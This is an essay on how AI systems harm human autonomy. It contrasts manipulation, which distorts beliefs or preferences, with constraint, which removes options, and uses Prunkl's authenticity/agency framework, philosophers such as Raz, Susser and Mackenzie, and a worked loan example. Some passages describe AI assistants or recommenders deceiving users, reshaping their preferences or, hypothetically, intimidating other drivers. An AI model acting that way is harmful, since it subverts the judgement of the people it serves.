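# Manipulation and constraint: two kinds of AI harm to human autonomy

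## Human autonomy and the two ways AI can harm it

Human autonomy, usually glossed as "self-government", is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in a relevant sense their own. Artificial intelligence (AI) can damage this capacity in two ways. In manipulation-based harm, an AI system distorts a person's beliefs, motives or way of deciding, so that the person acts unhindered but on motives that are no longer quite their own. In constraint-based harm, an AI system removes a person's liberties or opportunities, or makes them harder to use, so that the person knows what they want but cannot act on it.

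Carina Prunkl (2023) drew this division with policymakers in mind in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*. Prunkl, a philosopher then at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, first published the three-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2022. It starts with the practical complaint that many sets of AI guidelines promise to protect human autonomy, but their writers mean different things by it.

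### Autonomy in people and in machines

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, substantially revised August 2025), to be autonomous is to be one's own person and to live by motives that are not the product of manipulation. Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, is a narrower idea. The autonomy at stake in AI policy is personal autonomy, which someone can have or lack in any part of life. An addicted smoker may lack it only with cigarettes and govern the rest of their life well, and the same could be true of a person who cannot stop using one particular app.

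Philosophers also distinguish basic autonomy, which most adults have unless illness or oppression prevents it, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy matters a great deal morally and legally because it makes people responsible for what they do and bars others from running their lives for their own good. An AI system can plausibly harm someone's autonomy by making them less autonomous in one matter, even if they keep their basic autonomy.

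The usual philosophical distinction between autonomy and freedom is harder to reconcile with Prunkl's division. In this usage, freedom concerns whether a person can act without obstacles, and perhaps with enough money and power to succeed, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are the person's own. A locked door would then take away a person's freedom but not their autonomy, and constraint-based harm would not be a harm to autonomy. Prunkl adopts a wider sense, in which an autonomous person must have an *effective* capacity to act and hence real options. Some philosophers likewise hold that a person who lives under severe constraint by others lacks autonomy even if they chose to enter that position. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a regulator who used only the narrow sense would look for manipulation and overlook constraints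 such as a refused loan.

Engineers also use "autonomous" to describe a machine that runs without a human operator controlling or supervising it. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, objected to this usage in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group called the term "somewhat of a misnomer" for artefacts, because autonomy in the ethical sense means setting one's own norms and goals, and only human beings do that. It usually put the word in quotation marks when applying it to machines.

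The protest did not change the vocabulary. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, uses both senses of "autonomy" within a couple of pages. It states that AI systems have "levels of autonomy" and that those who build and run them should respect the "autonomy of individuals".

Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* that the autonomy of AI need not come at the expense of human autonomy, though some writers on AI ethics have feared that it does. Suppose Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and choose what he wants. She has given up no autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask John or to eat what he bought. Delegating a task to software is much the same, provided the person does it voluntarily and understands what they are agreeing to.

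The proviso is hard to apply, because Sarah's request may not have been voluntary if she really had no time to shop. Prunkl replies that dependence by itself cannot be the problem, since everyone depends on electricity and on other people, and that we should ask whether a given dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. That standard still needs to be spelled out. The shopping example also leaves out people affected by someone else's delegation, such as loan applicants whose bank automates its decisions. Prunkl accepts that such a system can seriously harm an applicant's autonomy, but denies that it does so *because* it runs unsupervised. That seems right, since a rejected applicant loses the same options whether a program or a clerk made the decision. Greater machine autonomy may still make such cases more common, and Prunkl allows that risks to people's agency could become more pressing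 as the systems spread.

### What AI guidelines mean by autonomy

In 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The group lists respect for autonomy first among its four ethical principles. Prunkl reports that the group took this principle to rule out "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation" by AI systems.

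Other bodies linked autonomy to human control over machines. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies took the principle of autonomy to mean human control over these systems and knowledge about them. It held that people should be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions, and that a user should be able to step in or switch a system off. The OECD's 2019 wording, which Prunkl quotes, asked for a "capacity for human determination". A revision in May 2024 replaced this with "capacity for human agency and oversight", which is closer to the idea of supervising a machine. Other writers speak of protecting human decision-making power. Prunkl also cites a survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, who found that AI principles typically invoke autonomy as the reason for human control of technology. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional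 body for computer scientists, and the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI use the word without defining it.

The confusion occurs within single documents as well as between them. The High-Level Expert Group's formula includes coercion, which takes options away, alongside deception and manipulation, which leave the options in place but distort the choice among them. The European Group on Ethics tied autonomy to control over machines, then warned against applications that secretly reduce citizens' options and their knowledge, combining both kinds of harm in one phrase. *A Compilation Ethical Themes and Principles of AI in Recent Publications* groups the ability to choose between alternatives, the freedom to withdraw consent, and freedom from manipulation or surveillance under the heading "Freedom and Autonomy".

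The problem persists in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which has a section with "autonomy" in its title but does not define the word there. The findings in that section range from AI models' poor performance in some languages to emotional dependence on companion chatbots.

Prunkl uses a contrast to show why it matters that people use the word "autonomy" loosely, even if everyone agrees that autonomy is worth protecting. One policymaker wants to protect voters from online manipulation of the kind that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, attempted with data about Facebook users. Another wants the passenger of a driverless car to have authority over most of the car's functions. Both could say that they are defending human autonomy, yet their measures have almost nothing in common. The first policymaker is worried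 about how voters came to prefer a candidate, since they can still vote for anyone they like. The passenger may have a clear and independent wish to turn left, but the car might not do it. Adding a steering wheel would not protect the voter, and the passenger would gain nothing from a ban on deceptive techniques such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

Prunkl's own argument about delegation complicates the car example. A passenger who knowingly hires a car without controls has delegated the driving, much as Sarah delegated the shopping. Authority over a machine protects autonomy where people would otherwise lose a say they wanted or needed to keep, but this does not mean that every machine should have an override for every person in it. Calls for "human control" also tend to leave open which humans should have it. Prunkl notes of one proposal to let humans decide what to delegate that a system's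 design requirements differ radically depending on whether "humans" means users, operators or citizens.

### Authenticity and agency

Prunkl splits the definition of autonomy into two conditions, both necessary, and sorts the harms under them. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own, and not the product of manipulative or distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, with meaningful options and the freedom to take them. Much of the disagreement among the guidelines arises because some people are thinking of authenticity when they call for protection from manipulation and deception, while others are thinking of agency when they insist on keeping control over decisions.

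| Condition | Harm | How AI could cause it, according to Prunkl |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Manipulation | A system finds weak points in people's decision-making by analysing large amounts of data, and someone exploits them |
| Authenticity | Adaptive preference formation | A recommender pre-selects what people see, and their preferences shift to fit the selection |
| Authenticity | Deception and adaptive belief formation | Social media algorithms amplify conspiracy theories and so shape what people believe |
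| Agency | Loss of opportunities | A racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care |
| Agency | Loss of freedom | Military drones restrict basic liberties directly; large-scale surveillance does so indirectly |
| Agency | Loss of competence | People routinely hand over social, medical or financial decisions and lose the ability to make them |
| Agency | Paternalism | A system overrides a person's will for that person's own good |

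Some entries have more support than others. Prunkl cites early studies for the claim that people's preferences adapt to recommendations, and suggests that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, may reinforce the effect. Prunkl called full paternalism by AI systems "mostly future talk", although critics had already raised the issue with health apps. The article predates ChatGPT, and its examples of manipulation are recommender systems on search engines and social media. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was describing chatbots that developers can tune to be more persuasive.

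Prunkl's placement of competence and coercion is open to question. Competence covers the skills of understanding, deliberation, planning and self-control, which a person needs both to form a judgement and to carry it out. Philosophers in the tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes usually pair authenticity with competence, whereas Prunkl pairs authenticity with agency and lists the loss of competence as one harm among several. Prunkl names coercion alongside deception and manipulation in the article's opening paragraph but gives it no entry. Prunkl's article on machine autonomy treats coercion as a way of impeding people's freedoms, which puts it under agency.

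Three terms for influence recur in the debate about AI and autonomy. Rational persuasion influences people by giving them honest reasons that they are free to weigh. Coercion makes someone act by using force or threats to remove the alternatives or make them unacceptable. Manipulation is neither of these, and works by subverting a person's decision-making. Prunkl calls it "often covert", though philosophers dispute whether it must be hidden. The contrast between coercion and manipulation predates that debate about AI, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz had drawn it by 1986.

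### Two questions to ask of an AI system

For practical use, Prunkl turns the conditions into questions about any given system:

- Does its use lead to the unwarranted distortion of a person's beliefs, motivations or decisions?
- Does its use limit basic liberties or opportunities, or otherwise prevent people from carrying out decisions that matter in their lives?

A social media feed can draw people into spending more time on it than they would approve of if they stopped to think. They can close the app at any moment, so the harm lies in distorted judgement. An automated loan refusal, by contrast, leaves the applicant's wish for a house as much their own as before, but changes their option set, meaning the courses of action open to them and what each requires of them. In cases this clear, the questions help distinguish the two kinds of harm, and they point to different evidence. An investigator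 would study the feed's effect on its users' judgement, but would study the lender's criteria and whom they exclude.

Friends, teachers and advertisers all shape what people want, so the question about distortion depends heavily on which influences count as "unwarranted". Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, who considers a desire authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. Researchers therefore cannot establish manipulation merely by watching what users do. They have to give users the chance to reflect and then find out whether they endorse their decisions.

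This standard is testable and takes the user's own view seriously, but it has a well-known weakness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, critics of such theories object that manipulation or oppression may have distorted the reflection as much as the desire. Requiring a further act of reflection to validate the first starts a regress. Defenders add conditions, for instance that the reflection must be free of distorting influences or that the desire must have the right kind of history. In a test of an AI system, a user's endorsement is therefore good evidence but not proof, especially if the same system has shaped the user's outlook for years.

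The question about liberties and opportunities does not include the word "unwarranted", so taken literally it covers every limit, including a bank's sound refusal to lend to someone who cannot repay. Prunkl addresses this in the next step by asking policymakers to decide which options and freedoms are essential to autonomy and which trade-offs among them are acceptable. Policymakers should then list the freedoms, opportunities and decisions that a system could affect, for better or worse, and tell citizens about any trade-off. This work is political, and measuring the system cannot replace it.

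AI can also support autonomy, and Prunkl writes that its effects can be felt "positively or negatively". Prunkl observes that a system can support authenticity by helping people think through a complicated decision and overcome their biases, as in clinical decision-making. AI may also support agency by giving people new opportunities, such as through the personalised education and better assistive technologies that the United Nations panel mentions. How often these benefits occur is much less certain. The panel lists autonomy among the subjects on which evidence is "still emerging", and adds that existing studies capture snapshots of people's dealings with AI, not their cumulative effect.

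## How manipulation and constraint each change a choice

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves them alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A robber with a gun takes away a shopkeeper's option of keeping both his money and his life, though the shopkeeper sees his situation clearly. A supplier who lies to the same shopkeeper about a rival's goods leaves him free to buy from either of them, but he will base his choice on false information.

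According to Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Raz thought that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A person can therefore lack adequate options even if nobody has coerced her. Raz imagined a man in a pit who can choose only among trivial things, and a hounded woman who can think only about staying alive, and counted neither as autonomous. Many AI systems that take options away threaten nobody. A bank's scoring program that turns down an application does not coerce the applicant in any ordinary sense, but on Raz's account the refusal could still damage her autonomy if her remaining options are inadequate.

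Raz also cared about who had narrowed the options. Two people may face the same choices, one because of natural conditions and the other because someone deliberately interfered. Burra explains that, on Raz's view, the deliberate interference always invades autonomy, while the natural conditions need not. Coercion can insult a person by treating them as someone who does not run their own life, even when the options they lose hardly matter. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) describes the account as deeply relational for reasons like this. Counting the options before and after would not capture the insult, and the model of choice below has the same limitation.

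### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Doctors need a patient's consent before treatment, and a patient who has been pushed into agreeing may not have consented. In the same year as Raz's book, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King published *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, which sorted influence into rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, calls this the predominant scheme in bioethics. Under this scheme, manipulation covers everything between reasoned argument and threats the person cannot resist.

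Faden, Beauchamp and King gave the example of a patient who needs a drug. The doctor could convince him with reasons or coerce him into taking it. Or she might make it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and he might then take the drug because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. They classed this as manipulation. Their category also includes changes to the options themselves, which would not count as manipulation under Raz's contrast.

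Blumenthal-Barby objects that the middle category, manipulation, is much too broad. It would include a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a hard day. Bioethicists have usually held that rational persuasion is always permissible and coercion almost never is, but no similar rule could cover such different influences. Blumenthal-Barby would drop the label and ask separate questions about each influence, including whether it blocks or burdens the person's options and whether the person is aware of it. Those two questions come close to separating constraint from manipulation again.

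Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, adapted the scheme to digital technology. They distinguish two ways to influence a decision: changing the options and changing how the person understands them. Their running example is a manager who wants the sales team at a car dealership to work late. She can change how her staff see an existing option by arguing that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission. She can also change the option itself by offering overtime pay. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion, because she acts openly and her staff can still say no.

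If a manager threatens to fire anyone who goes home early, she coerces her staff by leaving them only one acceptable option. They still make the decision, and they can explain it afterwards by saying that they had no choice. If she makes the same threat without the authority to fire anyone, and her staff still stay late, she has deceived them about their options, which haven't changed. To classify the influence, an observer has to find out whether the threat is real.

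Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence on someone's decision-making that the person is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that the manipulator acts intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting the person's vulnerabilities. Online manipulation is the use of information technology to do this. Of these features, only hiddenness is strictly necessary, and many philosophers reject even that requirement, since nagging and guilt trips are done openly.

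The definition can classify a single company's practices differently. The ride-hailing firm Uber sent its drivers maps that mixed current passenger demand with predicted demand. Susser and colleagues judged the maps manipulative because they misled drivers about where they could make money. Uber also lined up a driver's next trip before the current one had ended. Drivers might well feel pressured by this, but they could see what was happening, so Susser and colleagues did not class it as clearly manipulative, though they added that there might be other reasons to object to it.

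### Options, beliefs and preferences

A simple model of choice makes these distinctions easier to apply. It has three parts: the set of available options *S*, with a cost *c*(*i*) for each option *i*; the person's beliefs *B*(*i*) about each option; and their preferences *V*, meaning how much they value what they believe each option would bring. The person picks the option with the highest value after costs, *V*(*B*(*i*)) − *c*(*i*).

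Constraint changes *S* or *c*, while manipulation changes *B* or *V*. People can also be wrong about costs, as in the case of the bluffing manager. The false belief about *c* is then part of *B*, and the influence is deception.

Manipulation can change a person's preferences even when their beliefs are all correct. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) reports that the political theorist Alan Ware's 1981 account of manipulation included changes to a person's tastes and values, and to the weight that reasons carry in their decisions. Noggle's own early theory, from 1996, covered desires and emotions as well as beliefs. It held that a manipulator tries to make these states fall short of their ideals, for instance by making someone believe something false, feel an emotion that does not suit the situation, or pay too much attention to something that hardly matters. Misplaced fear or attention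 counts here as a change in preferences, since it alters the weight a person gives to facts they may already know. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die.

The model can be used to identify which part of a choice an influence changes, but not whether the influence is wrong. Honest advice also changes beliefs, a good argument can change what someone values, and the manager's overtime pay changes the options by improving one of them. Raz uses the word "perverts", and Prunkl "unwarranted", to mark the bad changes, but it is hard to say what makes a change bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can influence people without telling them anything new, and that dressing up for a job interview is an attempt to influence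 someone by non-rational means. Few people would call either manipulation.

### Three loans

A hypothetical borrower is choosing between three loans. By her own values, and with correct information, loan A is worth 10 to her, loan B 6 and loan C 2, in arbitrary units. Left to herself, she takes A. But a scoring system could withdraw A, an AI assistant could convince her that A is worth only 5, or the lender could attach a penalty of 5 to A.

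| What happens | What A seems to be worth to her | What A would really give her | What she takes | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | A, worth 10 | 0 |
| The scoring system withdraws A | Not on offer | Not on offer | B, worth 6 | 4 |
| The assistant misleads her about A | 5 | 10 | B, worth 6 | 4 |
| The lender adds a penalty of 5 to A | 5 | 5 | B, worth 6 | 4 |

She ends up with loan B every time and is 4 worse off than she was at first. The withdrawal and the penalty are constraints, and the false belief is manipulation, or at least deception. Neither constraint is coercion as Susser and colleagues understand it, because she can still choose between B and C and might also be able to do without a loan. Prunkl's category of agency harms is wider than coercion, as it has to be to cover cases like this.

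A record of her behaviour would show only that she used to prefer A and now takes B, not which of these had happened. The record would look the same if she had not been harmed. Suppose that A really carried a hidden charge that made it worth only 5, and an honest assistant told her so. She would still switch from A to B, and would be 1 better off. A researcher who found that an assistant had moved thousands of customers from one loan to another would know that it had influence, but not whether it had harmed anyone's autonomy.

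A person can also be harmed without changing her behaviour. Any penalty above 4 makes the borrower switch to B, but a penalty of 3 does not, because A is still worth 7 to her after she pays it. She still takes A but is 3 worse off, and counting only the customers who switched would miss this harm. A lie must also be large enough to change her choice. If the assistant convinces her that A is worth 7, she still takes A and receives the full 10.

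A lie that doesn't affect someone's decision is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as a "success concept", meaning that it occurs only if it affects the person's decision-making. Since such effects are often hard or impossible to establish, they concentrate on manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Building an assistant to understate the value of cheap loans would be a manipulative practice even if a particular customer ignored the assistant.

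The figure of 4 measures how much worse the outcome is, not the harm to her autonomy. Susser and colleagues describe friends who know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you worry about your weight. Without telling you why, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will probably see them, and you decide not to drink. You agree that this was the better decision, but they have still manipulated you. An assistant could likewise trick the borrower out of a bad loan and into a good one. Her outcome would improve, but she would still have reason to object to how it came about.

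An investigator needs evidence about each part of the model to tell the cases apart. The lender's records would show whether A was on offer to this borrower and at what price. An interview would show what she believed about A, which the investigator could compare with the real terms. If she knew about the penalty, she could correctly give it as her reason for taking B, whereas the deceived borrower would also give a reason, but it would be false. Interviews are less useful when the scoring system withdrew A without telling her, since she may not know that the loan existed.

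Leaving an option unmentioned can also make it hard to tell the two kinds of harm apart. Suppose the lender's app stops displaying A, but anyone who telephones can still get it. The loan is still formally one of her options, but she doesn't know it is there. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whom Noggle quotes, remarks that much of what people call restricting someone's alternatives happens through missing information about them. If hardly anyone would think of telephoning, it seems reasonable to say that the app has made A harder to get as well as harder to know about.

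### What correct information can repair

Suppose someone now gives the borrower full and accurate information about every loan. If the assistant had misled her, she learns that A is worth 10 and takes it, and her loss disappears. If the scoring system had withdrawn A, the information may help her to complain or to look for another lender, but it does not put the loan back on offer. If A carried a penalty, she already knew about it, and A is still worth only 5 to her until the lender removes the penalty.

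Conversely, guaranteeing every customer access to A would not help the deceived borrower, who already had access but did not want it. Requiring lenders to disclose their terms therefore addresses manipulation, while a rule against unfair refusals or charges addresses constraint. This is the model's most practical result, because a regulator with evidence only of behaviour could easily choose a remedy that has no effect.

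The truth can come too late to repair the choice. If A is on offer for a week and the borrower learns the truth after ten days, she has lost the option as well. The deception has become a constraint, and only reopening the offer would help. Choices about jobs, medical treatment or elections often have deadlines like this, so lies about them can have the same effect.

A single act can also affect different people through different parts of the model. Noggle retells a case by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. The admitting officer refuses, so Smith announces that he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. The police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Smith made the police falsely believe he might kill himself. The admitting officer knew about the plan, but Smith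 had removed refusal as a workable option. Noggle calls the first psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation. In the terms used here, Smith deceived the police and constrained the officer, although "manipulate" covers both in ordinary English.

Susser and colleagues have doubts about their own distinction for a related reason. Manipulators often change a person's situation to interfere with how the person decides, and a website that rearranges itself for each visitor does this constantly. They conclude that the person and the situation always have to be studied together. That is a fair warning against putting every system in one category, but separating them is still useful, because someone who wants to undo the damage has to know whether the visitor lost an option, acquired a false belief, or both.

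### Measuring the loss

The borrower's loss of 4 depends on the baseline used to measure it. Philosophers of coercion have argued about baselines since Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969), because threatening someone means proposing to make them worse off than some baseline. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral one, which is what ought to happen. Nozick's example was a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, since the slave is normally beaten, but a threat relative to the moral one, since no one ought to treat another person that way.

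The loans raise the same problem. Suppose a biased scoring system has never offered A to people like this borrower. She has always had to take B, so she has lost nothing against the statistical baseline, and comparing her position before and after a software change would show no harm. But she loses 4 against the moral baseline every time she borrows. Or suppose A was an introductory offer the lender had promised for only one month. She may be disappointed when it ends, but it is hard to see how anyone has wronged her.

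Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one preferred by the person receiving the threat or offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that preference cannot decide every case, because people would also prefer free electricity, and the company that cuts them off for not paying is hardly coercing them. A moral baseline gives more plausible answers, but it requires a view about what lenders owe borrowers.

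Even a real loss of 4 might not harm her autonomy if she has enough left to choose from. Raz asked whether a person's options are adequate, and two ordinary loans may well be. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that we should instead judge a set of options by whether it is optimal. That stricter standard would make it easier to object to removing the best loan, though Wall also denies that there is a plausible case for providing everyone with an optimal range of options, or even an adequate one.

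A harder problem arises when an influence changes the borrower's preferences. Suppose the assistant never gives her false information, but over several months it keeps bringing up monthly repayments and the danger of missing one, until she cares about low repayments far more than she used to. Loan A has higher repayments than B but costs less in total. It is now worth only 5 to her, while B is still worth 6, so she takes B. By her earlier values she has lost 4, but by her present values she has gained 1. Correct information would not change her mind, because she already has it. Such influence is plausible. Susser and colleagues imagine banks that aim advertisements for high-interest loans at people who are financially desperate, and these advertisements need not contain any false statements.

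It is disputed which values we should use to measure her loss. If we use her earlier values, we treat every change of mind as a possible injury, including changes that come from experience or a friend's good advice. If we use her present values, the loss shrinks as the influence becomes more thorough, so an assistant that completely remade her preferences would appear to have done her no harm. The same difficulty arises with adaptive preferences, where a shortage of options changes what a person wants.

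One could instead ask whether her new preference is faulty, but philosophers disagree about how to judge that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that an influence is manipulative if the influencer regards the resulting state of mind as faulty, while others hold that it must be faulty in fact. The first test is hard to apply to software, which may have no opinion about how much anyone should fear a missed repayment, so an investigator would have to examine the opinions of the people who designed or deployed it. An objective test avoids this problem, but it requires somebody else to decide how much a borrower ought to care about her monthly repayments, and respecting her autonomy was supposed to mean leaving that decision to her.

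It may be easier to judge how the preference came about. If documents showed that the lender had tuned the assistant to exploit customers' fear of debt, that would be strong evidence of manipulation, whatever the right attitude to debt is. A regulator could forbid the practice on that basis. A court setting the borrower's compensation would still need to decide whether she had lost 4 or nothing.

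## The published frameworks compared

Prunkl's first article on authenticity and agency included little on how philosophers decide whether a preference is a person's own. Prunkl's fuller 2024 version presents authenticity as the internal dimension of autonomy, which depends mainly on conditions within the person, and agency as the external dimension, which depends mainly on the person's circumstances. Other philosophers and several groups that classify AI risks divide the subject differently, so whether a biased loan refusal counts as a harm to autonomy depends on which scheme an investigator uses.

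### Internal and external conditions

Prunkl's internal dimension contains two sets of conditions. Competency conditions cover abilities such as minimal rational thought, self-reflection and self-control, as well as adequate information. Authenticity conditions specify when a desire truly reflects the person who has it. Philosophers disagree mostly about authenticity, since everyone's desires come partly from their surroundings.

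On procedural accounts, a desire is authentic if the person has endorsed it in the right way, whatever the desire is for. The early versions by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin required people to reflect on a motive and identify with it as part of their deepest self. In Christman's later version, authenticity also depends on how they acquired the motive and whether they can accept it as part of their life story. Substantive accounts add requirements about values. Some rule out certain desires, such as the desire to be enslaved, while others require a minimum of self-respect.

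Suppose a man lets a chatbot choose his job, friends and meals, and after long and careful thought he is still happy with the arrangement. A procedural account could accept that he is autonomous, but a substantive account might hold that nobody can autonomously want to be governed so completely. A regulator who took the substantive view would have grounds to overrule the man's considered wishes, supposedly for the sake of his autonomy. One who took the procedural view could object only if something had distorted the man's reflection, which may be hard to establish. Prunkl uses an example about recommender systems to argue that both accounts can condemn the same case, and does not choose between them.

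The external dimension also has two sets of conditions. Freedom conditions cover basic liberties, such as practising a religion or expressing a political view. Opportunity conditions require adequate access to opportunities, which depends on a person's social, political and personal circumstances. Someone may be legally free to take any job in a town and still have no realistic chance of getting one. Prunkl notes that liberal theories agree on a core of basic freedoms but disagree about how far those freedoms extend, for instance about whether content moderation by a social media platform violates free speech.

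AI often affects these conditions indirectly, as when a government uses facial recognition to watch its citizens. Prunkl concludes that regulating the design of such systems can only partly succeed, because their effect on people's agency comes mostly from how they are used.

Prunkl's earlier article listed both loss of competence and paternalism under agency. In 2024, Prunkl moved competence to the internal dimension and treated paternalism as a matter of a person's status, a further dimension that the article mentioned but did not develop. These changes suggest that the two original categories did not fit every harm well.

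### AI as a tool and as an agent

Prunkl also asks what part the AI system plays in a harm. It may be a tool that a person or institution uses for an end they have already chosen. Or it may act more like an agent by finding its own way to reach a goal, possibly one that its designers did not foresee or want.

A Facebook experiment that Kramer and colleagues published in 2014 illustrates the use of AI as a tool. They altered users' feeds to show mainly positive or mainly negative posts by friends. Users who saw mainly negative posts then shared more negative posts themselves, and those who saw mainly positive posts shared more positive ones. Prunkl regards this as manipulation because it changed people's behaviour without their knowledge and exploited their empathy. The researchers had decided in advance what kind of posts to show, and the system's only role was to let them do it on a large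 scale. One could still doubt whether changing the mood of someone's posts subverts a decision.

YouTube's recommendation algorithm is a mixed case, partly like an agent and partly a tool. The company wanted to suggest relevant videos but could not easily measure relevance, so it used time spent on the platform as a substitute. The algorithm then led viewers to increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos, which kept them watching. The programmers had not specified that content and probably did not intend it, and in this respect the system behaved like an agent. But the algorithm was also the company's tool, because the company had a commercial interest in keeping viewers and, in Prunkl's judgement, tolerated the result.

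Prunkl therefore treats the distinction as a way to notice different aspects of a case, not as two exclusive categories. Where people use AI as a tool, policymakers can restrict who uses it and for what. Where a system finds its own harmful methods, as in a thought experiment about a self-driving car that learns to intimidate another driver, engineers must also make the technology safer. The distinction helps identify who should act, but it does not separate manipulation from constraint, since either can result from how people use a system or from methods the system finds itself.

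### What Mackenzie's third dimension adds

The Australian philosopher Catriona Mackenzie set out a theory of autonomy with three dimensions in 2014, and Prunkl borrows from it. According to Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, the dimensions contain seven conditions:

- **Self-determination:** having basic personal and political freedoms, and having access to worthwhile opportunities.
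- **Self-governance:** having the necessary skills, and having an authentic practical identity, meaning the values and commitments that make a person's life seem worth living to them.
- **Self-authorisation:** being ready to answer for one's reasons, having self-respect and trust in oneself, and being recognised by others as someone entitled to run their own life.

Prunkl writes that authenticity closely resembles Mackenzie's self-governance and that agency closely resembles her self-determination. The match is imperfect because Prunkl treats manipulation as a harm to authenticity, while Mackenzie lists freedom from manipulation among the basic freedoms, alongside freedom from coercion, exploitation and violence. On Mackenzie's account, a manipulated voter has lost an external condition of autonomy, even if the effects show up in the voter's beliefs. Her classification makes sense if the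 question is what other people may do to the voter, and Prunkl's if it is which part of the voter's autonomy they damaged.

People can lack self-authorisation even when they have good options, adequate skills and values of their own, if they do not think it is their place to decide or if others treat them as though it is not. According to Penczek, when others keep refusing to recognise someone as autonomous, that person may lose self-respect and become less willing to defend their own reasons. Over a long period, their skills for self-governance may also suffer. Prunkl connects self-authorisation with worries about a "computer knows best" attitude in medicine and about online content that promotes demeaning stereotypes. Both could plausibly cause harm, though Prunkl does not measure how often either occurs.

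Mackenzie does not require all seven conditions in every case. Which ones matter most, and how much of each a person needs, depends on the purpose of the assessment, so a medical assessment may differ from a political one. An assessment can cover a whole life, one area such as finances, or a single decision. Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. She also insists that a lack of freedom, opportunity or recognition should not by itself be grounds for denying that someone is autonomous. Otherwise, the people most constrained by others would also lose their claim to decide for themselves.

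Penczek objects that the theory must also require a decision to fit the person's practical identity if it is to assess individual decisions. A woman could meet all seven conditions in general and still make one purchase that goes against everything she cares about. This matters for AI because a sales chatbot may only need to influence one decision.

### Psychology and circumstances together

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) try to avoid choosing between psychological and social theories of autonomy. In the chapter that sets out their account, *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, they compare Christman's theory with that of Marina Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires actual power over one's own life.

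Oshana imagines a woman who has chosen a subservient marriage. She has reflected on her values and finds the life satisfying, but she has no say in important family decisions and has not developed the skills to change her situation. Oshana denies that she is autonomous, although she seems to meet Christman's conditions. Oshana also imagines a successful, financially independent woman who wishes she could live that way. Oshana considers this woman autonomous despite the conflict between her life and her values, but Christman does not.

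Rubel and colleagues argue that procedural and substantive theories of autonomy can usually support the same judgments about which treatment is wrong, even when they differ on who is autonomous. Their account therefore includes procedural independence, which covers competence and a degree of authenticity, and substantive independence, which covers a person's circumstances. Substantive independence requires attractive options, some financial self-sufficiency, and enough security that others cannot interfere at will.

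They treat authenticity as evidence, whereas Prunkl makes it a strict requirement. If a woman would feel alienated from her preferences after thinking about them, something in her circumstances has probably gone wrong, though further facts could show otherwise.

Substantive independence also covers constraints that leave a person's options almost unchanged. Between 2004 and 2012, New York police made more than 4.4 million street stops. About half included a search for weapons, and 98.5% of those searches found none. Black people made up 52% of those stopped but 23% of the city's population. A single stop usually delayed someone only briefly, but Rubel and colleagues argue that the programme reduced residents' autonomy because their ability to go about their lives undisturbed depended on the whim of the police.

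Their account does not clearly separate manipulation from constraint in one respect. They hold that a competent person lacks substantive independence in a severely or deliberately restricted information environment. On this view, false or missing information is partly a fault in the person's circumstances, much as Mackenzie treats manipulation as a loss of freedom.

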